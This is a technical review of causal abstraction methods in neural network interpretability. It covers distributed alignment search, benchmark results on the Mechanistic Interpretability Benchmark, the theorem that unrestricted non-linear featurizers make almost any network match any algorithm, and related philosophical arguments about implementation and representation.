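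A researcher who intervenes on these features must decide what to do with the error, e = h − D(E(h)). If they drop it and run the network on D(f′), the output may change even when they leave every feature alone, and this change mixes with the effect of the intervention. If they add the error back, so that h′ = D(f′) + e, the network behaves exactly as before when no feature is changed. But e comes from the base input, so any information it contains about the variable keeps its base value. If the intervention fails, the researcher may have picked the wrong features, or the network may be using information in e.

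A separate problem is that the features are so numerous that many different settings of them decode to the same activations. Encoding h′ again may therefore not return the values the researcher set, whereas a rotation always returns them.

### Steering vectors

Researchers use steering vectors to control a language model's output, usually by adding a fixed vector v to its activations while it generates text, so that h′ = h + v. The new activations depend on the old ones, so steering is mechanism replacement too. It fits the framework less neatly than patching a feature does, because adding v twice shifts the activations twice as far, whereas patching a feature a second time overrides the first patch.

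A steering vector can also produce activations that no input would produce. Setting u₁ and u₂ both to 5 did this in the hand-built network for hierarchical equality. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give the extreme case of a hidden vector that has the same value on every input. This vector carries no information about the input, and patching it from one input to another changes nothing. Steering it to a new value might still change the output a great deal.

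A researcher who can predict the effects of interchange interventions knows something about how to control the network, but successful steering does not show how the network normally reaches its answers. Steering can still support a claim of causal abstraction if the researcher lists the steering interventions as the permitted ones and matches each to a change in the algorithm, though the claim then describes only how to control the network.

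### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from a proposed algorithm and looks for a rotation that makes the network match it. The procedure, from Geiger, Wu and colleagues, runs as follows:

1. Choose the algorithm's variables to look for, a location in the network, and the number of feature dimensions for each variable.
2. Start with a random orthogonal matrix Q, whose size is the number of activations at that location. Freeze the network's weights.
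3. Sample a base input and one source input for each variable.
4. Run the algorithm on the base, with each variable set to its value on its source. The result is the target label.
5. Run the network on the base. Rotate its activations with Q, replace each variable's dimensions with those from its source, rotate back and finish the run.
6. Compute the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gives the target label a low probability. Adjust Q by gradient descent to reduce it, and repeat from step 3.
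7. Measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) with the trained rotation.

The matrix is orthogonal because its inverse is then just its transpose. With a single variable, step 5 reduces to

h′ = h_base + PPᵀ(h_source − h_base),

where the columns of P are the perpendicular directions, each of length 1, that the variable occupies. The activations move towards the source's along those directions and stay put along all others.

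Searching through groups of units is impractical in a large layer, so researchers use gradient descent instead, but they still try many locations and subspace sizes. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) used settings typical of recent work, with one dimension for each yes-or-no variable and five epochs of training, in batches of 32, at every candidate layer and token position. After training, it linked two inputs whenever patching worked in both directions between them. Unlike a single average, the resulting clusters show on which inputs the algorithm describes the network well.

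### What DAS found in small networks

In the hierarchical equality experiment, the perfect score for the two equality checks came from the first hidden layer of a 16-unit network, using eight dimensions per check. With one dimension per check the score was 0.88, and with two it was 0.97. The best score fell to 0.57 in the second layer and to 0.50, which is chance, in the third, so the separate checks had largely disappeared by then.

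Geiger, Wu and colleagues also looked for the rival algorithm that copies the first object, but its IIA in the first layer never exceeded 0.52. They then tested whether the subspace for the first pair's equality also held the first object's identity by training a second rotation inside it. This rotation reached an IIA of only 0.51. The subspace apparently stored whether the objects were equal, but not the objects themselves.

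In a language experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained BERT, a 2018 language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", and a negation reverses the relation. The proposed algorithm records whether the first word entails the second and whether the sentences contain a negation, then combines the two. DAS found both variables in the ninth layer with an IIA of 1.00, using 256 of the 768 dimensions for each. However, a second rotation split the entailment subspace into separate representations of the two words, with an IIA of 0.98. BERT seems to have stored the words, from which later layers could work out the relation. A subspace can therefore get a perfect score for a variable even if it holds only the information needed to compute that variable.

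To check the method, Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. A large layer contains so many random mechanisms that some happen to be useful.

### Scaling up to Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended the method to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. Their version, Boundless DAS, replaces remaining brute-force steps with learned parameters, so that training also determines how many dimensions each variable gets. Without further training, Alpaca could say whether an amount of money lay between two given limits, and Wu and colleagues found that it did so with two yes-or-no variables, one for each limit. According to their summary, *Scaling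 interpretability with LLMs* (2023), this mechanism was robust to changes in the inputs and instructions.

Alpaca is small by current standards, but earlier DAS results came from much smaller models that researchers had trained for the specific task. The study showed that DAS could find simple algorithms in a general-purpose model.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers can score all these methods on the same interventions if each method supplies a featurizer and a set of features. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) on this idea. It uses GPT-2 small and three newer open models, the largest of which is Llama-3.1 8B. Its two tracks evaluate methods for finding circuits and methods for finding an algorithm's variables, and each track has a public leaderboard and private test data.

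The variable track covers five kinds of task, each with its own proposed algorithm:

- **Multiple choice.** For simple questions about the colours of objects, the algorithm finds the position of the right choice and then looks up its letter.
- **Science questions.** The ARC dataset of school science questions uses the same algorithm on harder material.
- **Addition.** The algorithm for two-digit sums has a variable for carrying the one.
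- **Facts about cities.** In the RAVEL dataset, separate variables hold a city's country, continent and language.
- **Indirect objects.** In the sentences about Mary and John, separate variables hold the repeated name and its position.

The inputs have to be chosen so that patching different variables should produce different answers. Suppose the correct choice is the fourth, labelled D, in the base question and the first, labelled Q, in the source question. Patching the position should make the model answer A, the label of the base question's first choice, while patching the letter should make it answer Q. In the addition task, patching the carry from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. Mueller and colleagues dropped examples that the model got wrong before any intervention.

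They compared DAS with masks over three kinds of feature: units, principal components and the features of published sparse autoencoders. As a baseline, they patched the whole activation vector. The table gives IIA in per cent for Llama-3.1, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Features | Position of choice | Letter of choice | Carry | Continent | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
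| DAS | 77 (91) | 94 (100) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) |
| Masked units | 66 (73) | 86 (100) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) |
| Masked principal components | 53 (74) | 65 (99) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) |
| Masked autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 80 (99) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) |
| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 77 (100) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) |

DAS has the highest average in every column, as expected, since it is the only method that constructs its features to match the algorithm. Mueller and colleagues treat its scores as a target for the others. The weak results of sparse autoencoders are more informative, because these are meant to provide better units of analysis, yet a mask over their features generally did no better than a mask over plain units. At the best layer for the position of the choice, patching the whole vector even did slightly better.

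The averages are hard to interpret because a variable may be absent from many layers, where no method should find it, so the highest achievable average is unknown. The best-layer scores avoid this problem but are often too similar to distinguish the methods. For the letter of the choice, all five methods reach 99 or 100, presumably because some layer holds the finished answer and little else of importance.

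None of the methods found convincing evidence of a carry variable. Gemma-2 2B scored at chance, and Llama-3.1 only a little better. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not carry the one at all, or may encode the carry non-linearly, in which case a rotation could not isolate it. The benchmark cannot distinguish these explanations.

For indirect object identification, the score is the squared error in predicting GPT-2 small's logit difference, so lower is better. For the repeated name, DAS scored 2.08, masked units 2.35 and whole attention heads 2.82. For the name's position, the three methods scored 2.20, 2.22 and 2.45. The four S-inhibition heads identified by Wang and colleagues therefore carry name and position signals that are partly separable.

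The circuit track needed its own measures, because researchers had used "faithfulness" both for preserving good performance and for reproducing the model's behaviour, good or bad. To measure how well circuits reproduce behaviour, Mueller and colleagues average the gap between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so lower scores are better. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, random circuits score 0.75, and the best method overall, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients, scores 0.03. Patching every connection exactly scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, where the gradient method scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suspect that the exact method, which is slow, suffered from having fewer examples. Researchers would have had trouble noticing this if each study had used its own task and score.

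### Later results on the benchmark

A public competition later in 2025 produced higher scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team added non-linear steps to DAS. In Llama-3.1, a version with a simple squashing function raised the average for continents from 75 to 84 and for countries from 58 to 70, but it did not help with the carry, scoring 53 against 54 for ordinary DAS. A more flexible version with a small neural network scored about the same. Arad and colleagues warn that such a featurizer may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, a concern that Sutter and colleagues' proof makes hard to dismiss.

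Research in 2026 has focused on what the scores mean. *PLOT* (2026) criticises test sets that mix pairs whose source changes the variable with pairs whose source leaves it unchanged. A method that finds nothing never alters the output, so it is right on every pair of the second kind. *PLOT* therefore scores the two kinds separately. In the tests on facts about cities, the expected answer stays the same half the time. Doing nothing would therefore score about 50 per cent, and the 58 per cent for countries is only slightly better than that.

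*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) tests a new method on the benchmark, using the same number of dimensions as DAS at each location and a random subspace of that size as a lower baseline. Its scores, like those of Mueller and colleagues, come from single runs. Three runs at one location varied by about ±0.9 points, roughly the effect of one test pair on the score, so a difference of a point or two is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

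In other studies, patching the part of a state that DAS learns often changes the output more than patching the whole state does. On CausalGym, an earlier benchmark of linguistic tasks, the effect of patching the learned part is typically two to three times as large. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) traces most of this excess to the training objective. Let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and let w be the gradient of the log odds of the source's answer over the base's. For small changes, patching the whole state changes the log odds by w·Δ. Patching a single direction d of length 1 changes them by (w·d)(d·Δ), and the effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to w·Δ.

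Suppose the log odds are a linear function of the hidden state with weights w = (1, 1), and the source and base states differ by Δ = (3, −1). Patching the whole state moves the log odds by 2. Patching only the first coordinate moves them by 3, because it leaves out the second coordinate's contribution of −1. Patching along the best single direction moves them by 3.24. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the shift towards the target answer grows, so training favours such directions whether or not they isolate the variable more cleanly.

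Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this explanation by changing only the objective used to train DAS. When they trained it with cross-entropy and applied it to the last state before the output, it moved the log odds in a film-review task 2 to 4.8 times as far as replacing the entire input did, across six small models. When they trained it to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

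IIA can miss the excess because it measures only which answer ranks first, not by what margin. But the excess cannot explain all of DAS's lead on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. When a city's country is patched and the question is about its continent, the answer should not change, so a stronger push towards the source's answer would lower the score.

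## Why unrestricted non-linear maps let almost any network match any algorithm

Distributed alignment search (DAS) normally searches only over rotations. Sutter and colleagues proved that if researchers allow any invertible featurizer instead, a match between a network and an algorithm shows almost nothing. Their proof came out in July 2025 and appeared at NeurIPS later that year.

### What the theorem states

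If five assumptions hold for a network and an algorithm for the same task, there are featurizers, one for each layer, that make the algorithm an abstraction under translation of the network. Each featurizer may be any one-to-one function from the layer's space of activations onto itself, however irregular. The featurizers cannot change the network's input or output, so the algorithm must take the same input as the network and output the answer to which the network gives the highest probability.

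The match covers only interventions whose values come from actual inputs, not arbitrary numbers. A researcher may set a feature to the value it takes on another input, or to the value it takes on that input when an earlier feature is patched from a third, and so on. The result is therefore weaker than a match under every possible intervention, but DAS and similar methods use these interchange interventions, so the theorem applies to the evidence researchers collect.

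The assumptions are these:

- The inputs are countable, which means that one could in principle list them one after another.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- Every output is reachable from every layer. For each answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes that answer strictly more probable than the others.
- The network is wide and deep enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
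- The network solves the task on every input.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task reaches an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 per cent with some featurizer, so a perfect score gives no reason to prefer one algorithm to another.

### A case with four inputs

A very small network is enough to show how this happens. It reads two bits, b₁ and b₂, and answers whether they are equal. Its hidden layer has two units, h₁ = 2b₁ − 1 and h₂ = 2b₂ − 1, which turn each 0 into −1 and leave each 1 as it is. The rest of the network computes

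|h₁ + h₂| − |h₁ − h₂|

and answers "equal" if the result is positive and "unequal" if it is negative. The result is positive whenever h₁ and h₂ have the same sign and negative whenever their signs differ, for any two non-zero numbers and not only for −1 and 1.

| Number | Input (b₁, b₂) | Hidden state (h₁, h₂) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) | equal |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | unequal |
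| 3 | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | unequal |
| 4 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | equal |

Two rival algorithms solve the task, each with one intermediate variable V:

- The first-bit algorithm sets V to b₁ and answers "equal" if V = b₂.
- The equality algorithm sets V to 1 if b₁ = b₂ and to 0 otherwise, and answers "equal" if V = 1.

Most people would say this network uses the first-bit algorithm, because h₁ stores the first bit and the comparison comes later. Interchange interventions on the plain units support this. Patching h₁ gives the first-bit algorithm's answer for all 16 combinations of base and source, but the equality algorithm's answer for only 8.

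No other single straight direction makes the network match the equality algorithm on all 16 base-source pairs. Suppose the direction is at angle θ to the h₁ axis and the base is (1,1). Patching in the source (1,0) along this direction produces the hidden state (1 − sin 2θ, cos 2θ), and the network gives the required answer, "unequal", only if cos 2θ is negative. Patching in the source (0,1) produces (−cos 2θ, 1 − sin 2θ), and the network answers "unequal" only if cos 2θ is positive, so no angle satisfies both conditions. Patching both units would work, but only because it replaces the whole layer and so copies the source's answer.

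Unlike a rotation, a non-linear featurizer can map the hidden state of input number k to the code (k, k), so that either coordinate alone identifies the input. If a researcher patches the first coordinate from source input i into the code for base input j, the result is (i, j). When i and j are the same, the code is unchanged. Otherwise, it is a mixture that no input produces. With four inputs, there are twelve such mixtures.

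The featurizer's inverse has to turn each mixed code into some hidden state, and so far nothing determines which. The researcher can therefore work out what the algorithm would answer on base j with V taken from source i, and choose a hidden state to suit:

- if the algorithm answers "equal", the inverse sends (i, j) to (10i + j, 10i + j)
- if the algorithm answers "unequal", the inverse sends (i, j) to (10i + j, −10i − j)

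The network already answers "equal" for every state of the first form and "unequal" for every state of the second. The twelve new states differ from one another and from the original four, so the map remains invertible. Here are the results for the base (0,0), which is input number 1:

| Source | Mixed code | First-bit algorithm | State chosen for it | Equality algorithm | State chosen for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
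| (0, 1) | (2, 1) | equal | (21, 21) | unequal | (21, −21) |
| (1, 0) | (3, 1) | unequal | (31, −31) | unequal | (31, −31) |
| (1, 1) | (4, 1) | unequal | (41, −41) | equal | (41, 41) |

When the source is (0,1), the first-bit algorithm compares the source's first bit, 0, with the base's second bit, also 0, and outputs "equal". The equality algorithm copies the source's result and outputs "unequal". With its own featurizer, each algorithm scores 16 out of 16.

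The featurizer must also map the rest of the plane invertibly. So far it matches sixteen hidden states with sixteen codes, and the point (1,1) is on both lists. It can send the other fifteen codes, treated as hidden states, to the fifteen hidden states that are not codes, and leave every remaining point where it is. The resulting map is discontinuous. For instance, (−1,−1) moves to (1,1) while the points immediately around it stay put. A smooth invertible map would work just as well, because finitely many points in a plane can slide to any new positions without colliding while the plane stretches smoothly between them.

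The construction works for both algorithms, even though they disagree on eight of the twelve mixed codes. It would work for any of the 2¹², or 4,096, ways of assigning the two answers to the twelve codes. One of these assignments comes from an algorithm that stores the input's number and answers "equal" whenever the stored number differs from the current input's. Nobody would propose this algorithm as an explanation of the network, but it also gets a perfect score.

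### The general proof

Sutter and colleagues extend the construction to many variables and layers. They assign each of the algorithm's variables to one feature, placing causes in earlier layers than their effects and keeping at least one feature spare in every layer. They then show by induction that suitable featurizers can satisfy three conditions at each layer:

- Each variable assigned to the layer is a function of its own feature.
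- The spare features determine the values of all variables in earlier layers.
- When the rest of the network runs from the layer's activations, patched or not, its answer is the algorithm's answer.

At the input layer the featurizer does nothing. The third condition holds there because the network solves the task, and the other two are trivial. Suppose now that the conditions hold up to some layer. If the next layer has no variables assigned to it, its featurizer can leave the activations alone. Otherwise the construction goes as follows:

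1. List every state that the layer can reach before anyone patches it. There is one for each input together with each combination of patches in earlier layers.
2. Give the k-th state on the list the code (k, k, …, k). Any single feature now identifies the whole state, and with it the values of all the algorithm's variables so far. This secures the first two conditions.
3. Consider the mixed codes that patching this layer would create. In each one, the patched features carry the sources' values and the spare features still carry the base's, which is enough to work out the algorithm's answer.
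4. Let the inverse featurizer send each mixed code to an unused state from which the network gives that answer. This secures the third condition.

A counting argument shows that there are enough unused states for the fourth step. The network has finitely many layers and features, so each combination of patches amounts to a finite list of inputs. Because the inputs are countable, there are only countably many such lists, and therefore only countably many ordinary states and mixed codes.

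Uncountably many states produce each answer. By assumption, some state gives the answer a strictly higher probability than any other answer. Suppose its probability is 0.6 and the runner-up's is 0.3. Any state that changes each probability by less than 0.15 keeps the same answer most probable. Because networks are continuous functions, every state within some small distance of the first one meets this condition. These nearby states are uncountable, and removing the countably many already in use still leaves uncountably many. Every mixed code can therefore have its own state.

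For an algorithm with variables in several layers, the induction also requires the network to keep the artificial states distinct through later layers. The assumption that different inputs never share a hidden state does not quite guarantee this, because no input produces the artificial states. A layer of ReLU units, for example, can map a whole region of them to a single point. This problem does not arise if all the patched features are in one layer, as in the case with four inputs and in most DAS experiments.

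### What the featurizer contributes

To map a mixed code to an activation, the researcher has to know which inputs the code came from, what the algorithm would answer, and which activations make the network give that answer. Working out the algorithm's answer means carrying out the algorithm's own computation, which the researcher does while designing the inverse featurizer. The network only has to have activations that produce each answer, and any network that can give both answers has them, however it solves the task.

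On an ordinary run, the featurizer and its inverse cancel out, so the network's real computation produces the answer. When the researcher patches a feature, the inverse featurizer looks up a state that produces the right answer, so the intervention bypasses the mechanism it is supposed to reveal.

Both coordinates of the code (k, k) hold complete information about the input, so a match may also reveal little about where the network represents a variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement between two models under corresponding interventions need not show where the low-level model represents each variable.

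A rotation is much more constrained than an unrestricted non-linear map. In the plane, a single angle fixes all twelve patched states at once, so we can't move one to a convenient place without moving others. This constraint makes a linear match somewhat informative, although Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that even rotations and other linear maps can fit spurious features. Hilary Putnam raised the same general difficulty in philosophy when he argued that, with a free enough choice of mapping, any ordinary object implements any finite computation.

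### How realistic the assumptions are

The requirement that the network solves the task matters only for runs in which the patch changes nothing, because the featurizer cannot affect the answer in those runs. Suppose the two-bit network gave the wrong answer to all four inputs. The four combinations in which base and source are the same would be wrong, but a featurizer could still place all twelve mixed codes correctly, giving an IIA of 75 per cent. With 1,000 inputs, the same construction would reach 99.9 per cent. This helps to explain how Sutter and colleagues could get near-perfect scores from untrained language models.

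If the network solves the task, every answer that is correct for some input can be reached from every layer, because that input's own activations lead to it. Reachability is in doubt only for answers that are never correct and for networks that fail the task. A language model scores each possible next token (a word or part of a word) by comparing its final state with a vector for that token. When tokens far outnumber dimensions, some may be unable to score highest, though earlier work cited by Sutter and colleagues suggests that this is rare in practice. For the layers before that final step, *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that the usual transformer block, which normalises its input before each operation and adds the result back, can produce any output vector from some input vector. Attention without this arrangement may lack this property, as may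 an ordinary layer of ReLU units.

A network can be too small to match some algorithms. One with twelve layers cannot fit an algorithm with fifty steps that must happen in sequence. The two-bit network also needs its spare hidden unit, because if the layer had only one dimension, a patch would overwrite all information about the base input, including the second bit, which the first-bit algorithm still needs. Modern language models have thousands of units per layer, so depth is the more likely obstacle.

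The assumption that inputs are countable holds for language models, since there are only countably many finite texts, and for digital images, which consist of finitely many pixels with finitely many values each. In theory, the networks that Sutter and colleagues trained on hierarchical equality are an exception. Their inputs are vectors of real numbers, so their hidden states could fill an entire region and leave no unused states in it. On a real computer, though, numbers have finite precision, so even these inputs are finite in number.

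Finite precision also makes the number of unused states finite, which looks like a more serious objection, but a less wasteful construction needs far fewer of them. The code (k, k) needs a single feature that can tell all inputs apart, and a 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values. For a yes-or-no variable, however, the patched feature only has to hold the variable's value, while the spare features hold the input's number. Patching then creates just one new code per input, the one with the opposite value, so the two-bit network would need four new states instead of twelve. A layer of sixteen units with 16 bits each has 2²⁵⁶ possible states, far more than a study with a million inputs would need, as long as a reasonable share of them leads to each answer.

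### Whether networks keep their inputs distinct

The strongest assumption is that different inputs never share a hidden state, and some networks violate it. For example, the hand-built network for hierarchical equality discards the first object, so no featurizer can recover it for an algorithm that needs it later.

Training does not seem to produce such clean losses. Sutter and colleagues ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a trained network for hierarchical equality with three layers of 16 units, and found no two inputs with the same hidden state. They repeated this with ten random seeds. They also estimated the smallest distance between any two states by comparing all the samples with a random 10,000 of them:

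| | Closest pair overall | Closest pair with different equality values |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.085 | 0.16 |
| Layer 1 | 0.00057 | 0.011 |
| Layer 2 | 0.00045 | 0.012 |
| Layer 3 | 0.00033 | 0.015 |

By the third layer, the two closest inputs overall are about 45 times closer together than the two closest inputs that differ in whether one of the pairs is equal. The network has kept the individual objects distinguishable, as the theorem requires, but made the differences between them very small. A featurizer would have to magnify those differences enormously to use the first object, so the information would be hard to exploit.

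Sutter and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, a block in a randomly initialized transformer maps different states to different outputs. The block adds something to its input, and the last step in computing that addition is multiplication by a matrix of weights. With all the other weights held fixed, two different states could produce the same output only if one of the weights had one exact value. Initial weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, so the probability of hitting that value is zero, and it remains zero when summed over countably many pairs of states. The proof covers only models that have not yet been trained. It treats weights and activations as real numbers and concerns a layer's activations at all token positions together.

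Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, extended this to trained models and to the last token's state alone. They treat the squared distance between the states that two prompts produce as a function of the model's weights. If the model uses smooth activation functions such as GELU, this function is analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It is not zero everywhere, because they describe one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different states. Random initial weights therefore give the prompts different states with probability 1. A step of gradient descent cannot map a region with volume into a set without volume, so the result still holds after any finite number of training steps, for prompts up to a fixed length.

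They also looked for collisions directly, counting two prompts as colliding if their last-token states were within one millionth of each other. Among 100,000 prompts, which make about 5 billion pairs, they found none in any of the models they tested. In Llama-3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. For GPT-2 small and a small Gemma model, they took the ten prompts with the closest states and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. Their algorithm for reconstructing a prompt from the hidden states at one layer recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 small exactly, including some made of random tokens.

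Collisions can be created deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding, and rounding can also cause them. Nikolaou and colleagues found none after reducing the precision of the weights to 8 or even 4 bits, but rounding the activations is riskier. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with 8-bit activations, but a small number with 4-bit activations, mostly in deeper layers. Its analysis excludes ReLU networks and training that clips gradients or uses low-precision updates. Because clipping and low precision are common, the evidence that large trained models avoid collisions comes more from the searches than from the proofs.

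All these results concern states that actual prompts produce. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that, across all possible vectors, transformer operations map some different vectors to the same output, even though the models are invertible on real inputs. The results also do not cover patches at token positions before the end of the prompt. In models like GPT-2, the state at a position depends only on the text up to that point, so two prompts that differ only later have identical states there, and a featurizer confined to that position cannot tell them apart.

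### The dilemma

The theorem creates what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who search only for linear featurizers may miss an algorithm that the network uses, as may have happened with the carry in two-digit addition. Allowing every invertible featurizer avoids this problem, but the theorem then guarantees that researchers will find a match whether or not the network uses the algorithm.

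There are many options between linear and unrestricted maps, such as invertible neural networks of various sizes. Larger ones can generally reach a higher IIA. At some size, the score begins to depend more on what the featurizer can compute than on what the network computes, but no known principle determines that size. Earlier work on probes had a similar problem, because a complex enough probe can memorise the answers it is supposed to find in the network. Researchers proposed several ways to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity but never agreed on one.

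Knowing how networks encode variables would help settle which featurizers to allow, but causal abstraction is one of the main tools for finding that out, and each class of featurizers already assumes an answer. A high score for a non-linear featurizer is weak evidence of non-linear encoding, because a flexible enough featurizer would score well anyway. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. Someone with independent reasons to expect linear encoding can restrict the search to linear maps, and anyone else has to balance accuracy against complexity.

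The network can still matter, because the theorem proves that a featurizer exists but not that training would find it. The featurizer in the proof is in effect an enormous lookup table, and writing it requires complete knowledge of the hidden states and of the network's response to each. Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. A researcher has a limited sample of inputs and a featurizer of limited size, and must find the map by gradient descent. The search may fail, or it may find a map that works on the training data but not on new inputs. For hierarchical equality, for instance, the non-linear featurizers that Sutter and colleagues trained never learned to match the algorithm that copies the first object, although the hidden states apparently contained all the information needed to do so.

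## The triviality problem in philosophy and the appeal to generalisation

Philosophers of mind faced a similar problem decades earlier. Many of them thought of the mind as a kind of computer, so they had to explain when a physical thing, such as a brain, carries out a particular computation. Hilary Putnam's early answer, from the 1960s, was that some mapping must link the thing's physical states to the computation's states, so that each step of the computation matches a change in the thing.

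### Rocks, walls and structured states

As Geiger, Harding and Icard recount, Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) later argued that this account makes computation trivial. For example, a rock warming in the sun would implement a machine that alternates between states A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same state twice, so we can give its states at four successive moments different labels, r₁ to r₄. If we map r₁ and r₃ to A, and r₂ and r₄ to B, the rock goes through the sequence A, B, A, B. A different mapping would give any other sequence. Searle argued similarly that, on this account, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

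The rock's mapping covers only what the rock did, not what it would have done if the machine had started in B. Requiring the right behaviour from every starting state is not enough to rule out trivial mappings. Suppose an object contains a clock and a dial that records the machine's starting state. Each combination of dial setting and clock reading is a different physical state, so a mapping can assign it whatever state the computation requires. The object then meets this requirement, even though whoever wrote the mapping did all the computing.

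David Chalmers answered in 1996 by requiring each state of the computation to be a list of components, much as a computer's memory is a list of cells. Each component must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and those parts must affect one another as the components do. A wall has no parts that affect one another in the way WordStar requires. Many philosophers concluded that such causal conditions had solved the problem.

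Geiger, Harding and Icard see causal abstraction as a more exact version of Chalmers's idea. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues shows that this idea does not prevent triviality if researchers may re-describe the system first. Their argument is stronger than Putnam's, which ignored causal structure altogether, because the re-described network responds to interchange interventions just as the algorithm requires. But it uses much the same trick, with a code that identifies the whole input in place of the clock and the dial.

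The theorem is also narrower than Putnam's argument. It covers only networks that already solve the task and keep their inputs distinct, so it does not imply that a wall implements a word processor. Restricting the analysis to the system's original parts would block the result. But that restriction would also rule out the rotation that revealed the two equality checks in a trained network, and few researchers would want to give that up.

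### Implementation and control

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but still define implementation as abstraction under translation, relative to a suitable class of featurizers. They call this "no computation without abstraction", after Jerry Fodor's "no computation without representation". They are inclined to treat the condition as both necessary and sufficient for implementation.

Their reason comes from a theory of explanation associated with the philosopher James Woodward. In this theory, we explain an outcome by identifying what would have changed it, which also tells us how to control it. A featurizer that makes a network match an algorithm provides this kind of control. For each variable in the algorithm, it specifies a change to the activations that makes the network behave as if the variable had changed, and changes to different variables do not interfere with each other.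 Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that we could take it as good news that such controls always exist.

They compare the theorem with internal model theorems, which let us infer something about the inside of a system from its success. In 1970, for example, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because Conant and Ashby's result links a regulator to one model, that of the system it regulates, while the theorem of Sutter and colleagues links a network to every algorithm for its task. Learning that the network implements one of these algorithms therefore adds nothing to the fact that it solves the task.

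The controls may also be useless in practice. Sutter and colleagues proved that the controls exist but had trouble finding some of them by training. Geiger, Harding and Icard concede that this difficulty might make us reluctant to call the result a good causal explanation. They cite the statistician Paul Holland's slogan "no causation without manipulation", which supports this reluctance if manipulation means something a person can actually do.

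### Representation and error

Explanations that cite a computation usually also claim that parts of the system represent something. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt three conditions for this from Harding's earlier work. A part R of a system represents a property P in a task if:

- R carries information about P.
- The system uses that information to perform the task.
- R can misrepresent P.

Suppose the second pair in the hierarchical equality task is a pair of faces, and the algorithm's variable B₂ records whether they have the same expression. On ordinary runs, B₂ is 1 exactly when the expressions match, and the answer depends on it. But if both faces are smiling and someone sets B₂ to 0, B₂ is wrong and so is the answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that whatever matches B₂ in a network or a brain inherits its meaning.

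In some systems it is hard to say what the representation is. The circuit with variables D₁ and D₂ has no component for the second pair, and a featurizer has to recover B₂ from both variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that we would have to identify the representation with the operations that put the circuit into the right condition. This is a much looser use of the word "representation" than usual.

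Misrepresentation raises another problem. Suppose a trained network treats one unequal pair as equal and therefore gives the wrong answer. The network seems to misrepresent the pair, but a slightly different algorithm, with that mistake built into its rule for B₂, would match the network perfectly. Under that algorithm, the network misrepresents nothing. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm without the mistake, even though it fits less well. Geiger, Harding and Icard offer two possible reasons for this preference. A larger system around the network might treat the answer as a mistake and tend to correct it, or the simpler algorithm might predict more.

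With an unrestricted featurizer, the researcher can even choose where the error lies. One featurizer can assign the misjudged pair the value "equal", which puts the mistake in B₂, while another can assign it "unequal", which makes B₂ correct and puts the mistake in the final comparison. The researcher can then choose patched states to fit either assignment. If the researcher fixes a rotation in advance, an experiment can locate the error by patching the feature from the misjudged input into other inputs and checking whether the network still behaves as if the pair were equal.

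### Generalisation as the missing condition

Geiger, Harding and Icard think that if we wanted to explain only one precisely specified behaviour, it would be hard to ask for more than abstraction under translation. But researchers see only a small sample of what a system does, and most tasks are open-ended, so they want an explanation that lets them predict what the system will do next.

Suppose a child can solve the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces, and we think she checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. If she can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect her to solve the task with shapes and arrows. If she fails, our first test did not measure the ability we had in mind, and whatever matched B₂ represented, at best, whether the faces were the same. The same problem can arise with a featurizer trained by distributed alignment search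 (DAS), because the variable it finds may exist only for the kind of input it was trained on.

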